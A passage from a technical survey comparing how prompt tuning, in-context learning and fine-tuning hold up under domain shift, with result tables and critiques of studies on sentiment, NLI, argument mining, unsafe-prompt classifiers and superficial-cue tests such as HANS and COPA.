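|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, each department in turn | 91.6 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| MNLI, each kind of text in turn | 76.6 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| IMDB film reviews, from Amazon | 88.5 | 89.4 | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| SST-2 film reviews, from Amazon | 86.2 | 87.6 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| SNLI, from MNLI | 75.4 | 76.6 | 79.3 | 88.2 |
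| SICK, from MNLI | 53.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 90.2 |

On the held-out parts of MNLI, the two remedies recovered 3.3 of the 4.8 points between the template and a model trained with target data, but on SICK they recovered only 5.3 of 33.5. SICK's sentences describe images and videos, and a separate project labelled them, so its boundary between "neutral" and the other labels may differ from MNLI's. Making the parts of MNLI more alike would not teach a model SICK's boundary. The leave-one-domain-out scores therefore overestimate performance on a separately built dataset.

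The remedies also helped BERT-base, raising its score on SICK from 55.2 with a template to 60.4. It's less clear that they work by correcting label-word drift. Vocabulary alignment alone added 1.7 points on MNLI and only 0.4 on the Amazon reviews, although MNLI's "yes" and "no" should depend much less on the subject of a text than the words of praise used for reviews. MNLI had more room for improvement, and some of the benefit may come from reducing overfitting in general.

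### A prompt that the model writes for each input

A method can use the differences between domains instead of removing them. *PADA* (Ben-David, Oved and Reichart, 2021) trains a T5 model with 220 million weights to describe each input in terms of the source domains and then use that description to label it. In the paper's example, a sentiment model is trained on reviews of restaurants, furniture, electronics and films. Given an airline review complaining about cold food and uncomfortable seats, it generates "restaurants", "food" and "chair" and uses these words as a prompt.

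They first find words that are typical of each source domain. Out of the words most strongly associated with a domain, they keep those that satisfy:

(count in all the other source domains) / (count in this domain) ≤ 1.5

For tweets about the protests in Ferguson, a limit of zero would keep only words that no other domain uses, such as "mikebrown". A looser limit adds words like "police", which can also be useful for other events. The method then gives each training text the five words from its domain's list whose embeddings are closest to the text's. It trains one model both to write the domain name and words for a text and to predict the label of a text that comes with its domain name and words.

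At test time the model writes its own prompt, which can include words outside the lists. In the experiment that held out tweets about the Charlie Hebdo attack, it described one of them as "Paris Siege", a domain name it had never seen in training.

Ben-David and colleagues train all the model's weights and, on the two classification tasks, add a new output layer instead of using label words. PADA is therefore closer to head-based fine-tuning with extra text in the input than to prompt tuning. The table gives average F1 scores over the held-out domains. The "Random words" version replaces the model's description with five words drawn at random from the source domains.

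| Task | Plain T5 | Random words | PADA | T5 tested on its own domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting rumours in tweets, 5 news events | 65.8 | 65.0 | 69.3 | 82.8 |
| MNLI, 5 kinds of text | 78.3 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| Finding the product features that a review mentions, 4 domains | 38.7 | 43.9 | 47.5 | 69.4 |

PADA beat plain T5 on all three tasks, but on the last one random words gave 5.2 of the 8.8 points gained, so much of that gain did not come from describing the domain. The evidence for the descriptions is stronger on rumours, where random words did not help. PADA also cut the average source drop there from 17 points to 8.7, although it still lost 25 points on Ferguson. Its scores rose with more source domains, while plain T5's sometimes fell.

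In Jia and Zhang's experiments on the Amazon reviews, PADA scored 88.8, below the 91.6 of RoBERTa-base with an ordinary head. The two pretrained models differ, so this does not show that the generated prompts did harm. But a method's gain over its own baseline may be smaller than the gain from choosing a different pretrained model.

### Soft prompts with unlabelled target text

*OPTIMA*, the method introduced in *Improving the Sample Efficiency of Prompt Tuning with Domain Adaptation*, keeps T5-large frozen and trains a soft prompt of 100 vectors. It learns from one labelled source dataset and from the target's training texts without their labels. This is domain adaptation from one dataset to another, so its results aren't comparable with leave-one-domain-out scores.

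The aim is a soft prompt whose predictions don't change when the input changes slightly, especially where the two domains overlap. For each source text x, the researchers look for a small change δ to its embeddings that alters the prediction as much as possible and also makes the text resemble the target domain:

δ* = argmax [ KL( f(x, P) ‖ f(x + δ, P) ) − log D(source | x + δ) ], with the length of δ at most ε

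Here f(x, P) is the model's distribution over the label words given soft prompt P, and D is a classifier that they train to tell the two domains apart. The second term is large when D mistakes the altered text for a target text. They then train the soft prompt to label x correctly and to give the same prediction for the altered version:

loss(P) = −log f(y | x, P) + KL( f(x, P) ‖ f(x + δ*, P) )

The experiments cover eight transfers among six datasets. With no labelled target examples, an ordinary soft prompt trained on the source domain averaged 62.1% accuracy and OPTIMA averaged 66.0%. Two similar methods that smooth the predictions without using target text averaged 63.6% and 64.0%, so the target text accounts for about half of OPTIMA's gain over the ordinary prompt.

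When transferring from MNLI to SICK, OPTIMA raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.2%. Roughly 57% of SICK's pairs are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have scored higher than either. On CB, another target, every soft prompt trained on SNLI scored below the 55.4% that frozen T5-large reached with a written prompt and no further training.

A few labelled examples helped far more than the unlabelled texts. The researchers continued training on eight labelled SICK examples per class and used another eight per class to choose the best version. The ordinary soft prompt then reached 72.9% and OPTIMA 74.8%. One would expect this if much of the shift lies in what the labels mean.

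The paper also reports that OPTIMA beats fine-tuning the whole model by a wide margin when labels are scarce. However, the fine-tuned model learned only from the few target examples, while OPTIMA had also trained on the full source dataset. The margin therefore reflects the source data more than the soft prompt.

Other methods described as cross-domain also use target labels. In *SPC*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2023) add a loss that ties the soft prompt to the embeddings of the input and the correct output. For their cross-domain tests, they train on the source domain and then on 16 labelled examples from the target domain.

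#### Mixed results for adversarial alignment

The OPTIMA researchers also tried training the soft prompt itself to hide the domain, as Jia and Zhang do with the whole model. This lowered accuracy in six of the eight transfers. They suspect that a soft prompt of about 102,000 numbers is too small to serve two competing aims.

The size of the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Ben-David and colleagues had a similar result when they trained all of T5. Adversarial alignment lowered its average on MNLI from 78.3 to 72.4. Alignment raised the MNLI score of Jia and Zhang's template by 1.0 point when they aligned each class separately, and by 0.2 when they did not. Aligning classes separately may help, but the difference between a gain and a six-point drop probably also depends on the model and on how carefully the researchers balanced the two training losses.

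### Training for attention to the prompt

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Concentrate Attention*, looked for properties shared by prompts that transfer well. They made three kinds of prompt for a frozen RoBERTa-large (a set of solved examples, a discrete prompt found by search and a soft prompt) from each of two source datasets. The accuracy of the six prompts on a third dataset, of film reviews, ranged from 55.5% to 86.2%.

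In the model's last layers, the better prompts tended to receive a larger share of the attention from the blank, and this share varied less from one input to the next. If a(x) is the total attention that goes from the blank to the prompt for input x, then:

strength = mean of a(x) over the inputs

fluctuation = standard deviation of a(x) over the inputs

Six prompts are too few to establish a cause. Solved examples, for instance, might transfer well for other reasons and also attract attention because they resemble the input. Li and colleagues therefore tested the idea by training prompts for these properties. For soft prompts, they minimise:

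L = λ₁ · L_label + λ₂ · (1 − strength) + λ₃ · L_stable

L_stable makes attention patterns more similar for inputs with the same label, and the λs are weights. A discrete prompt has no numbers to adjust in this way, so the method filters a list of candidate prompts by accuracy, strength and stability. A reinforcement-learning agent for each source domain then learns to pick a prompt for each input, and the final prediction combines the agents' choices.

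Each model was trained on a few examples from two datasets and tested on a third, using three sentiment datasets and three sentence-pair datasets. The new training objectives raised average accuracy on the held-out dataset by 1.42 points for soft prompts and 2.16 for discrete prompts. For ordinary prompt tuning, the gap between scores with and without a domain shift shrank from 6.7 points to 4.7.

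Half of these tests reveal little about domain shift, because the soft prompts had barely learned the tasks and there was almost nothing to transfer. On the sentence-pair datasets, which have two classes each, ordinary prompt tuning scored 41.2%, 49.8% and 49.7%. It did little better when trained on the target dataset, scoring 47.6%, 49.7% and 54.7%. On the sentiment datasets, the new objective raised prompt tuning's scores by 0.8 to 4.0 points, but the standard deviations were as high as 3.8.

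The best discrete method averaged 73.88% on the held-out datasets, and the best soft method averaged 64.61%. Li and colleagues suggest that soft prompts overfit the source, while real words give the model clearer guidance. But with few examples and a model of this size, soft prompts often fail even without a shift. The discrete methods also had an easier search, since they choose among prompts in ordinary words, some of which already work. This comparison is therefore better evidence about learning from few examples than about domain shift.

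Model size limits all the evidence on these remedies. The largest model that any of the four groups adapted with its own method was T5-large, which has 770 million weights, far fewer than the models in which prompt tuning caught up with fine-tuning. Larger models may leave less for the remedies to correct, or may respond to them differently. The gains were also reported by the researchers who designed each method, and they ran many of the competing methods themselves. The PADA result on Amazon reviews is a rare case of another group testing one of the methods, and it was much less favorable.

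### Learned prompts in image-text models

Prompts trained for CLIP have a related problem with new classes. CLIP labels an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and a method called CoOp replaces the words around the class name with trained vectors. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that these vectors overfit the classes seen in training and did poorly on other classes from the same dataset. It proposed CoCoOp, which uses a small network to produce an extra prompt vector from each image and generalised much better. *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) notes that CoCoOp did not fully solve the problem. Later methods often hold the trained prompt close to CLIP's original behaviour. Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization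 in Vision-Language Models*, compare methods on 11 datasets by the harmonic mean of accuracy on seen and unseen classes, which is high only if both are high. Untrained CLIP scored 71.70 and CoOp 71.66, so the trained prompt's losses on new classes cancelled out its gains on the training classes. Training two prompts, one for each aim, and blending them raised CoOp to 77.23, but PromptSRC, a 2023 method that constrains a single set of prompts, had already reached 79.97. Changes of visual style, such as from photographs to sketches, leave even less room for improvement. On four benchmarks that test such changes, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning*, list 79.6% for untrained CLIP, 79.9% for CoOp and 80.0% for CoCoOp. Their own method, which adjusts the prompt for each test image, reached 82.0%, but with a larger CLIP model its lead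 over the untrained model shrank to 0.3 points.

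## Large studies that cover many shifts at once

Most of the experiments so far use only a few datasets, so their results can depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Some larger studies test many models on many shifts, but their results differ on whether in-context learning or fine-tuning holds up better in a new domain. Much of the difference comes from how each team picked its shifts.

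### Shifts chosen because they are hard

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. For example, researchers often trained a sentiment model on one set of film reviews and tested it on another. The paper introduces BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks, each with one large training dataset and three out-of-distribution test sets.

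To choose the sentiment test sets, they fine-tuned T5-large on Amazon reviews, using a template, and tested it on every candidate dataset. They took at most one dataset from each text source, avoided those closest in meaning to the training data, and prioritized those where the score fell most.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Score | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 90.94 | Training |
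| DSC | Product reviews | 95.63 | Left out |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 92.69 | Left out |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 89.25 | Left out |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 75.16 | Test |
| SemEval | Tweets | 49.90 | Test |
| DynaSent | Difficult sentences, some written to fool a model | 47.38 | Test |

The three chosen test sets average 57.5, a source drop of 33 points. The three left out average 92.5, slightly above the score on Amazon itself, though two of them, DSC and IMDb, are easier because they have no neutral class. Even so, the same model looks either fragile or completely robust depending on which three datasets one picks.

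Yuan and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with larger ones, including LLaMA and GPT-3.5, that used in-context learning. Fine-tuning was clearly better on the source datasets when there was enough training data, but in-context learning was better on datasets outside the training distribution. The researchers recommend large models with in-context learning for inputs unlike the training data.

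The test sets favour that conclusion because they were chosen partly because a fine-tuned model did badly on them, without regard to where in-context learning is weak. The comparison also changes model size and method at the same time.

Models that scored better on the source data did not always score better on the shifted data. As models improved on MNLI, their accuracy on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models, first fell and then rose. ANLI accuracy stayed between roughly 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Five methods designed to make fine-tuning more robust did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

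### Shifts of topic

Calderon and colleagues looked mainly at natural changes of topic, such as from book reviews to beauty products, and deliberately avoided test sets built to be hard. They used every domain as both source and target. Their study covers seven tasks and more than 14,000 shifts. Of its 21 models, 12 were fine-tuned and had at most 737 million weights. The other nine, from 7-billion-weight models up to GPT-4, used in-context learning.

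Prompts for the second group contained examples from the source domain, usually four, so a domain shift changed only those examples. To limit costs, the researchers tested these models on three domains per task, with 200 test examples from each. The table compares GPT-4 with the best fine-tuned model on the same data. The first four rows show F1 scores, and the last three show similarity in meaning to a reference text.

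| Task | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, new domain | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Opinions on product features | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| Writing questions | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Summarising posts | 63.2 | 62.0 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
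| Writing review titles | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

GPT-4's average drop was smaller than the fine-tuned model's on six tasks and the same on the seventh. But GPT-4 scored higher on new domains in only three tasks, and in one of those by just 0.7 points. On question answering, the fine-tuned model dropped 0.2 points and still scored 12 points higher than GPT-4 on new domains. These are 2023 models, and Calderon and colleagues expected in-context learning to catch up soon.

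#### Model size and number of examples

Larger fine-tuned models scored higher on both old and new domains, and their scores generally dropped less on new domains, most clearly in classification. The trend was similar but less regular for in-context learning, where the largest Llama 2 model did much worse than smaller ones on two tasks.

More solved examples in the prompt usually raised scores on both kinds of domain, but sometimes made the drop slightly larger. GPT-3.5 often did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because it tended to copy the example's label. More training data also raised the fine-tuned models' scores. It reduced the worst drops in classification but made the drops larger in summarising posts and writing titles.

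One experiment froze RoBERTa-base's token embeddings during fine-tuning. This raised the average sentiment score on new domains from 91.7 to 92.2 and cut the worst drop on a target domain from 19.2 points to 13.0. It made almost no difference on MNLI. These results give slight support to the idea that leaving pretrained weights unchanged helps, though the rest of the model was still trained.

#### Drops that come from a harder target

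A source drop can be large just because the target is harder, so Calderon and colleagues measured how much of the variation in source drops they could predict from the gap between the two home scores. For fine-tuned models, the gap predicted 75% to 96% of this variation on five of the seven tasks. It predicted 2% to 60% of the variation in target drops across all seven.

This result is partly arithmetic, because the source drop equals the target drop plus that gap. If target drops hardly vary, the gap must account for most of the variation in source drops, even if every target drop is large. Source drops are therefore a poor way to compare shifts, but the shifts may still hurt performance.

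The two exceptions were sentiment and opinions on product features, at 34% and 27%. Fine-tuned models also had their largest average drops on these two tasks. In many other cases the score rose on the new domain, but a model trained on that domain would have scored even higher.

Differences in vocabulary did not reliably predict the performance loss either. The researchers measured how far word frequencies differed between each pair of domains and correlated this distance with the fine-tuned models' target drops. The correlation was 0.73 for sentiment and 0.54 for opinions on product features, but below 0.2 on four of the other five tasks. The argument that prompt tuning helps most on large shifts depends on ranking shifts by how different the texts look, and these results are another reason to doubt that this can be done.

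### Changes of topic and changes of dataset

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?*, suggest that the best method depends on the kind of shift. They tested twelve models and eight ways of using them on eleven tasks, mostly about arguments, such as judging which of two arguments is better. Some tasks hold out topics, others domains, and four use several languages. Each topic, domain or language appears in the test data exactly once, and they repeated every run with three random seeds.

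The table gives macro-F1 scores for the seven English tasks. Most columns are for DeBERTa-v3-base, a masked model with 86 million weights, but the frozen cloze prompts use RoBERTa-base. "Label gap" is a divergence that grows as the label proportions in the training and test data move apart. The last column shows head-based fine-tuning on randomly split data, where there is no shift.

| Task | Held out | Label gap | Frozen cloze | Prompt tuning | Head-based fine-tuning | Prompt-based fine-tuning | Head-based, no shift |
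|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two arguments | Topics | 0.1 | 48.3 | 54.8 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 89.0 |
| Similar arguments | Topics | 0.4 | 55.3 | 54.0 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 78.4 |
| For, against or no argument | Topics | 1.6 | 42.9 | 38.2 | 64.0 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Relevant evidence | Topics | 7.1 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 80.6 |
| Amazon reviews | Domains | 0.0 | 80.5 | 53.4 | 93.4 | 94.2 | 93.9 |
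| Stance on a topic | Datasets | 70.8 | 24.0 | 32.3 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 63.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another | Datasets | 12.8 | 40.9 | 43.2 | 55.6 | 60.2 | 95.4 |
| Average | | | 49.1 | 47.2 | 67.7 | 71.2 | 82.3 |

#### The benefit of a template

Prompt-based fine-tuning beat head-based fine-tuning on all seven tasks. Across all eleven tasks, the template raised DeBERTa's average from 72.3 to 74.6 and RoBERTa's from 69.1 to 71.3. It did not help BERT, which scored 66.8 with a head and 66.4 with a template. The researchers point out that BERT's pre-training also included a task about whole sentences, and that ALBERT, which had a similar extra task, gained little or nothing.

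Part of this advantage also appears without a shift. On random splits of the data, the template added 1.7 points for DeBERTa and 2.2 for RoBERTa, compared with 2.3 and 2.2 under shift. The main exception was classifying arguments as for, against or neither, where it added 3.7 points to DeBERTa's score without a shift and 10.6 with one. This comparison, which Jia and Zhang did not make, suggests that templates usually make a classifier better rather than more robust.

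#### Prompt tuning and LoRA

Prompt tuning averaged 47.2 and P-tuning 47.8, against 71.2 for training the whole model with a template. These scores are too low to show much about domain shift. The soft prompts had evidently learned almost nothing, since on Amazon reviews, which have two classes, prompt tuning scored 53.4, while a frozen RoBERTa with a cloze prompt and no training scored 80.5.

The learning rate was 0.0002, far lower than the one Lester and colleagues used, and the model was very small for prompt tuning. LoRA did well at the same learning rate, averaging 71.0. LoRA also made larger models practical to train, and a Flan-T5 model with 3 billion weights reached 73.1.

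#### Where in-context learning did better

For in-context learning, the researchers gave each model an instruction and the four training examples that shared the most words with the test input. On the English tasks, Orca-2 (13 billion parameters) averaged 66.2, GPT-3.5 averaged 64.9, and Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) averaged 60.4. All three scored below even head-based fine-tuning with DeBERTa.

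In-context learning did better on the stance and sentence-pair tasks, where label proportions differed most between the training and target data. Waldis and colleagues argue that fine-tuning fits a model to the proportions in its training data. Suppose 60% of the training texts are neutral and 20% are against, and a new text's wording is twice as likely in an "against" text as in a neutral one. The odds of "against" over "neutral" are then 2 × 20/60 ≈ 0.67, so a model fitted to those proportions should answer "neutral". If the two classes are equally common in the target data, the odds there are 2 and the right answer is "against". Four examples in a prompt tie the model much less closely to particular proportions.

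The explanation is plausible, but only two tasks support it. In those two tasks, unlike the others, each "domain" is a separate dataset with its own annotators. One of the sentence-pair datasets, HANS, was built to expose reliance on superficial cues. The evidence task has a label gap of 7.1, more than half that of the sentence-pair task, yet it is among the topic shifts for which the researchers favour fine-tuning.

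They also warn that GPT-3.5 may have seen some datasets word for word during pre-training. The two they name, RTE and SemEval 2016, belong to these two tasks. The fine-tuned models were also a weak baseline on stance, scoring about 30 on a three-class task.

Calderon and colleagues tested the effect of label proportions more directly. In their question-answering data, 20% of the questions in every domain have no answer in the passage. They resampled the data so that this share ranged from 5% to 40%. For RoBERTa-large, the average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but the worst target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6. Label proportions alone can therefore greatly reduce a fine-tuned model's performance, although this test did not include in-context learning.

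Differences in meaning between the training and test texts explain the results less well than the researchers suggest. They measured these differences by how cleanly a clustering algorithm could separate the two sets. The stance task had the highest score of the seven, 86.7, and in-context learning did better there. The task where the template helped most had the lowest score, 28.7. The more consistent pattern is that fine-tuning held up when only the topic changed and did badly when the dataset changed.

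This also reconciles the results with those of Yuan and colleagues, who tested only shifts from one dataset to another. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) later found similarly, in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, that models with strong results on familiar benchmarks did markedly worse on unseen datasets. Training on several benchmarks together helped.

### A 2026 comparison on unsafe prompts

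Companies often put a small classifier in front of a chatbot to catch harmful requests. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compares such classifiers with a larger model that had only a written prompt. The classifiers have 400 million weights and were trained on 29,095 labelled prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. The larger model, Ministral 3 8B Instruct, has 8 billion weights.

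The next table shows some of the results. The first three columns give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe prompts. The last column gives the share of prompts wrongly flagged in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous. The encoder reads text in both directions, like BERT, and the decoder predicts the next word.

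| Model | Aegis 2.0 (source) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, full fine-tuning | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 |
| Decoder, head, full fine-tuning | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 |
| Decoder, template, full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 |
| Decoder, template, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 |
| Decoder, template and reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 |
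| Ministral 8B, prompted | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 |

Every trained model beat the prompted one on Aegis, but the trained models were 8 to 23 points behind on WildJailbreak, which includes prompts rewritten to get past safety checks. They also flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, compared with 2% to 3% for the 8B model. The 8B model caught 94.7% of the truly toxic prompts in OR-Bench, so it was not simply lenient.

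Changing the threshold for calling a prompt unsafe would not fix this. When the researchers set the thresholds of the models with a classification head so that they caught as many unsafe prompts as the 8B model, those models still flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as the 8B model did.

On ToxicChat, some trained models did better than the 8B model and others did worse. ToxicChat contains real user traffic, while WildJailbreak and OR-Bench are synthetic. As in the larger studies, in-context or prompted models had the clearest advantage on datasets made to be difficult.

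The comparison doesn't show that prompting caused the difference. The 8B model is about 20 times larger, comes from another family and may have seen the test data in pre-training. The training data may also have led the classifiers to flag too many prompts, since repeated examples raised the share of unsafe prompts to 59%, compared with 53% in the Aegis test set.

Comparisons among the small models are cleaner. On the decoder, using a template instead of a head made little difference on WildJailbreak and ToxicChat. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, did worse than full fine-tuning on all three outside corpora when the models were trained only on the labels. Its learning rate was probably too high, because a later search on the encoder found a better rate that closed the gap with full fine-tuning on Aegis.

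The text the models were trained to write mattered more. For some models, the researchers added a one-sentence reason after each label in the training data. This raised LoRA's score on WildJailbreak from 55.7 to 69.0 and reduced the share of harmless prompts it flagged from 66% to 29%. The model gives its verdict before its reason, so the reason cannot affect the verdict at test time, and the gain must come from training on the extra text.

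### What averages hide

In the study by Calderon and colleagues, most of in-context learning's apparent advantage in robustness over fine-tuning comes from one of the seven tasks, opinions on product features. Fine-tuned models dropped by 23 points on that task, and even GPT-4 scored only about 50 on it. Across all seven tasks, the average drop was 4.6 points for fine-tuned models and 1.2 for in-context learning. Without that task, the averages would be 1.5 and 0.8.

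Averages within a task can also hide large failures. RoBERTa-large lost 3 points on average when it moved between sentiment domains, but its worst target drop was 19.8 points. Gains on easier domains offset losses on harder ones, so the changed label proportions in question answering hardly affected the average.

An average over many shifts is a poor guide to how a model will do on one new domain. In Calderon and colleagues' data, a fine-tuned model's score on a new domain usually correlated with the score of a model trained on that domain, at about 0.7 or more on five of the seven tasks. Its correlation with the score on the source domain was never above 0.31. A small labelled sample from the target domain is therefore more informative than a high score on the source.

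These studies provide very little evidence about prompt tuning. Calderon and colleagues and Alderete and colleagues did not test soft prompts, and the ones Waldis and colleagues tested had barely learned their tasks. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (Raja and Vats, 2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on small GPT-2 models, but it changed the wording of the prompt rather than the domain.

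None of these teams followed a prompt-tuned model in deployment, where topics, users and label proportions can change over time. ToxicChat comes closest to real use, but it is a fixed collection of past prompts, and Alderete and colleagues scored each model on it only after training.

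## Test sets built to expose superficial cues

When a model's score falls on a new topic or dataset, it is hard to tell why, so some researchers test for one specific weakness. They choose a superficial cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, and test the model on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. A model that has learned the task should do about as well as before, while one that relies on the cue should fail.

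The best-known example is word overlap in tasks like MNLI, where the model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it. When a hypothesis in MNLI reuses the premise's words, it nearly always follows. A model can therefore answer "entailment" for such pairs without working out who did what to whom. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, illustrate this with two pairs:

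| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The president was advised by the doctor. | The doctor advised the president. | Yes |
| The president advised the doctor. | The doctor advised the president. | No |

The hypothesis shares its main words with both premises, so the cue suggests "yes" both times.

HANS, a dataset from 2019, contains only pairs with high overlap. Some hypotheses rearrange the premise's words, as in the table. Others copy consecutive words from the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced") or a complete clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept"). Neither quoted hypothesis follows from its premise, but half of the hypotheses in HANS do. A model that always answers "yes" therefore gets 100% on that half, 0% on the other and 50% overall.

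### Prompt-based fine-tuning on HANS

There was some reason to hope that templates would help, because they work with few labelled examples. A new classification head needs many, which give the model more opportunity to pick up cues. Kavumba and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning all of RoBERTa-large's weights with a template, using 16 examples per class. They trained on either MNLI or SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind, and averaged the results of three runs.

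| Trained on | Kind of overlap | Accuracy where overlap helps | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Rearranged words | 99.0 | 9.3 |
| MNLI | Unbroken run | 99.6 | 3.9 |
| MNLI | Complete clause | 97.4 | 8.9 |
| MNLI | Average | 98.7 | 7.4 |
| SNLI | Rearranged words | 87.8 | 57.0 |
| SNLI | Unbroken run | 90.9 | 20.6 |
| SNLI | Complete clause | 95.3 | 17.6 |
| SNLI | Average | 91.3 | 31.7 |

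The model trained on MNLI answered "entailment" for about 96% of all pairs, and its overall accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. Training on SNLI gave 61.5% overall, but the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points on misleading pairs with rearranged words.

The researchers then shuffled the words of the test sentences, which destroys their meaning but leaves the overlap intact. The MNLI-trained model scored 92.3 on shuffled pairs where overlap helped and 6.8 where it misled, almost the same as before, so it evidently made little use of word order. The SNLI-trained model's score on the misleading pairs fell from 57.0 to 16.7, so it had been using word order there.

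### Cues in the hypothesis or answer alone

The people who wrote MNLI's hypotheses often used words like "not" and "never" to contradict the premise, so a classifier can use these cues to beat guessing without seeing the premise. Kavumba and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on the hypotheses alone and split the test set by whether this classifier labelled each pair correctly. Their prompt-based model scored 69.5% on the MNLI pairs that the classifier got right and 38.6% on the rest.

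This split depends on a hypothesis-only model that scored a surprisingly high 90.1% on MNLI. A simple word-based classifier had reached 53.9% in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), and stronger models have not done much better. RoBERTa scored 62.0% in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), and T5-XXL scored 64.2% in *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025).

No one seems to have published an explanation. RoBERTa scores about 90.2% on MNLI when it sees both sentences, so the premises may have reached the model by mistake. The SNLI result, 71.9%, looks normal, since *Adversarial NLI* reports 71.8% for the same kind of test.

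If the model did see the premises, the pairs "without cues" are just the ones that RoBERTa gets wrong anyway. The reported averages imply that they make up about 9% of the test set. A low score on them is weak evidence about cues. HANS is better evidence because it doesn't use a model's mistakes to determine which pairs are misleading.

Kavumba and colleagues also used COPA, where a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. If someone tips a bottle, the liquid is more likely to pour out than to freeze. An earlier study had split COPA's questions by whether RoBERTa could answer them from the choices alone. With 32 or fewer training examples, prompt-based fine-tuning did about equally well on both groups (77.7% and 76.8% at 32 examples). With 100, it scored 84.6% on the questions RoBERTa could answer this way and 80.0% on the others, which suggests that the fine-tuned model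 had begun to use cues in the choices.

Another split of COPA showed a much larger gap. The researchers shuffled the words within each answer choice, left the question intact and found that RoBERTa could still answer 78% of the questions. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the prompt-based model scored 83.0% on the questions that most models could solve this way and 55.7% on the rest. However, shuffled answers still contain useful information. "Poured" suggests that the bottle was tipped wherever the word appears, so some of these cues may be ordinary knowledge of the world.

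### How fine-tuning teaches the cue

*Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) examined how the effect of the overlap cue changed as the number of training examples grew from zero to 512 per class. The study also used RoBERTa-large and the same template, with five random training sets of each size.

Besides HANS, they used two other tests in which word order matters. PAWS contains question pairs such as "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" and the same question with the names swapped. The Scramble Test contains comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man", paired with either the same sentence or its reversal. The table gives F1 scores for QQP and PAWS and accuracy for the rest. All the trained models had 512 training examples per class.

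| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, no training | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| The same, with a penalty on weight changes | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| The same, with 18 of 24 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| Head-based fine-tuning | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

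Training raised scores on the ordinary tests by more than 30 points but lowered them on all three challenge sets. On HANS pairs with rearranged words, accuracy approached 100% when word overlap suggested the correct label and fell below 10% when it suggested the wrong one. Three other pretrained models showed the same pattern.

The untrained model scored 62.6 on HANS, but guessing would give 50% because HANS has only two classes, compared with 33% on MNLI. The researchers got two classes by adding together the probabilities of "maybe" and "no". If the model gives "yes" 40%, "maybe" 30% and "no" 30%, its answer becomes "does not follow" at 60%. An unsure model will therefore often answer "does not follow", which is correct on misleading pairs. This bias can't explain the whole score, because it costs points on pairs where overlap helps, but the untrained model was still far from reliable.

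The number of examples mattered more than the length of training. A model trained for many passes over 32 examples per class did better on HANS than one trained for the same number of steps on 512 per class. The researchers suggest this is because a larger sample contains more pairs in which word overlap coincides with entailment, and hardly any counterexamples.

Their remedy keeps the weights close to their pretrained values:

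L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

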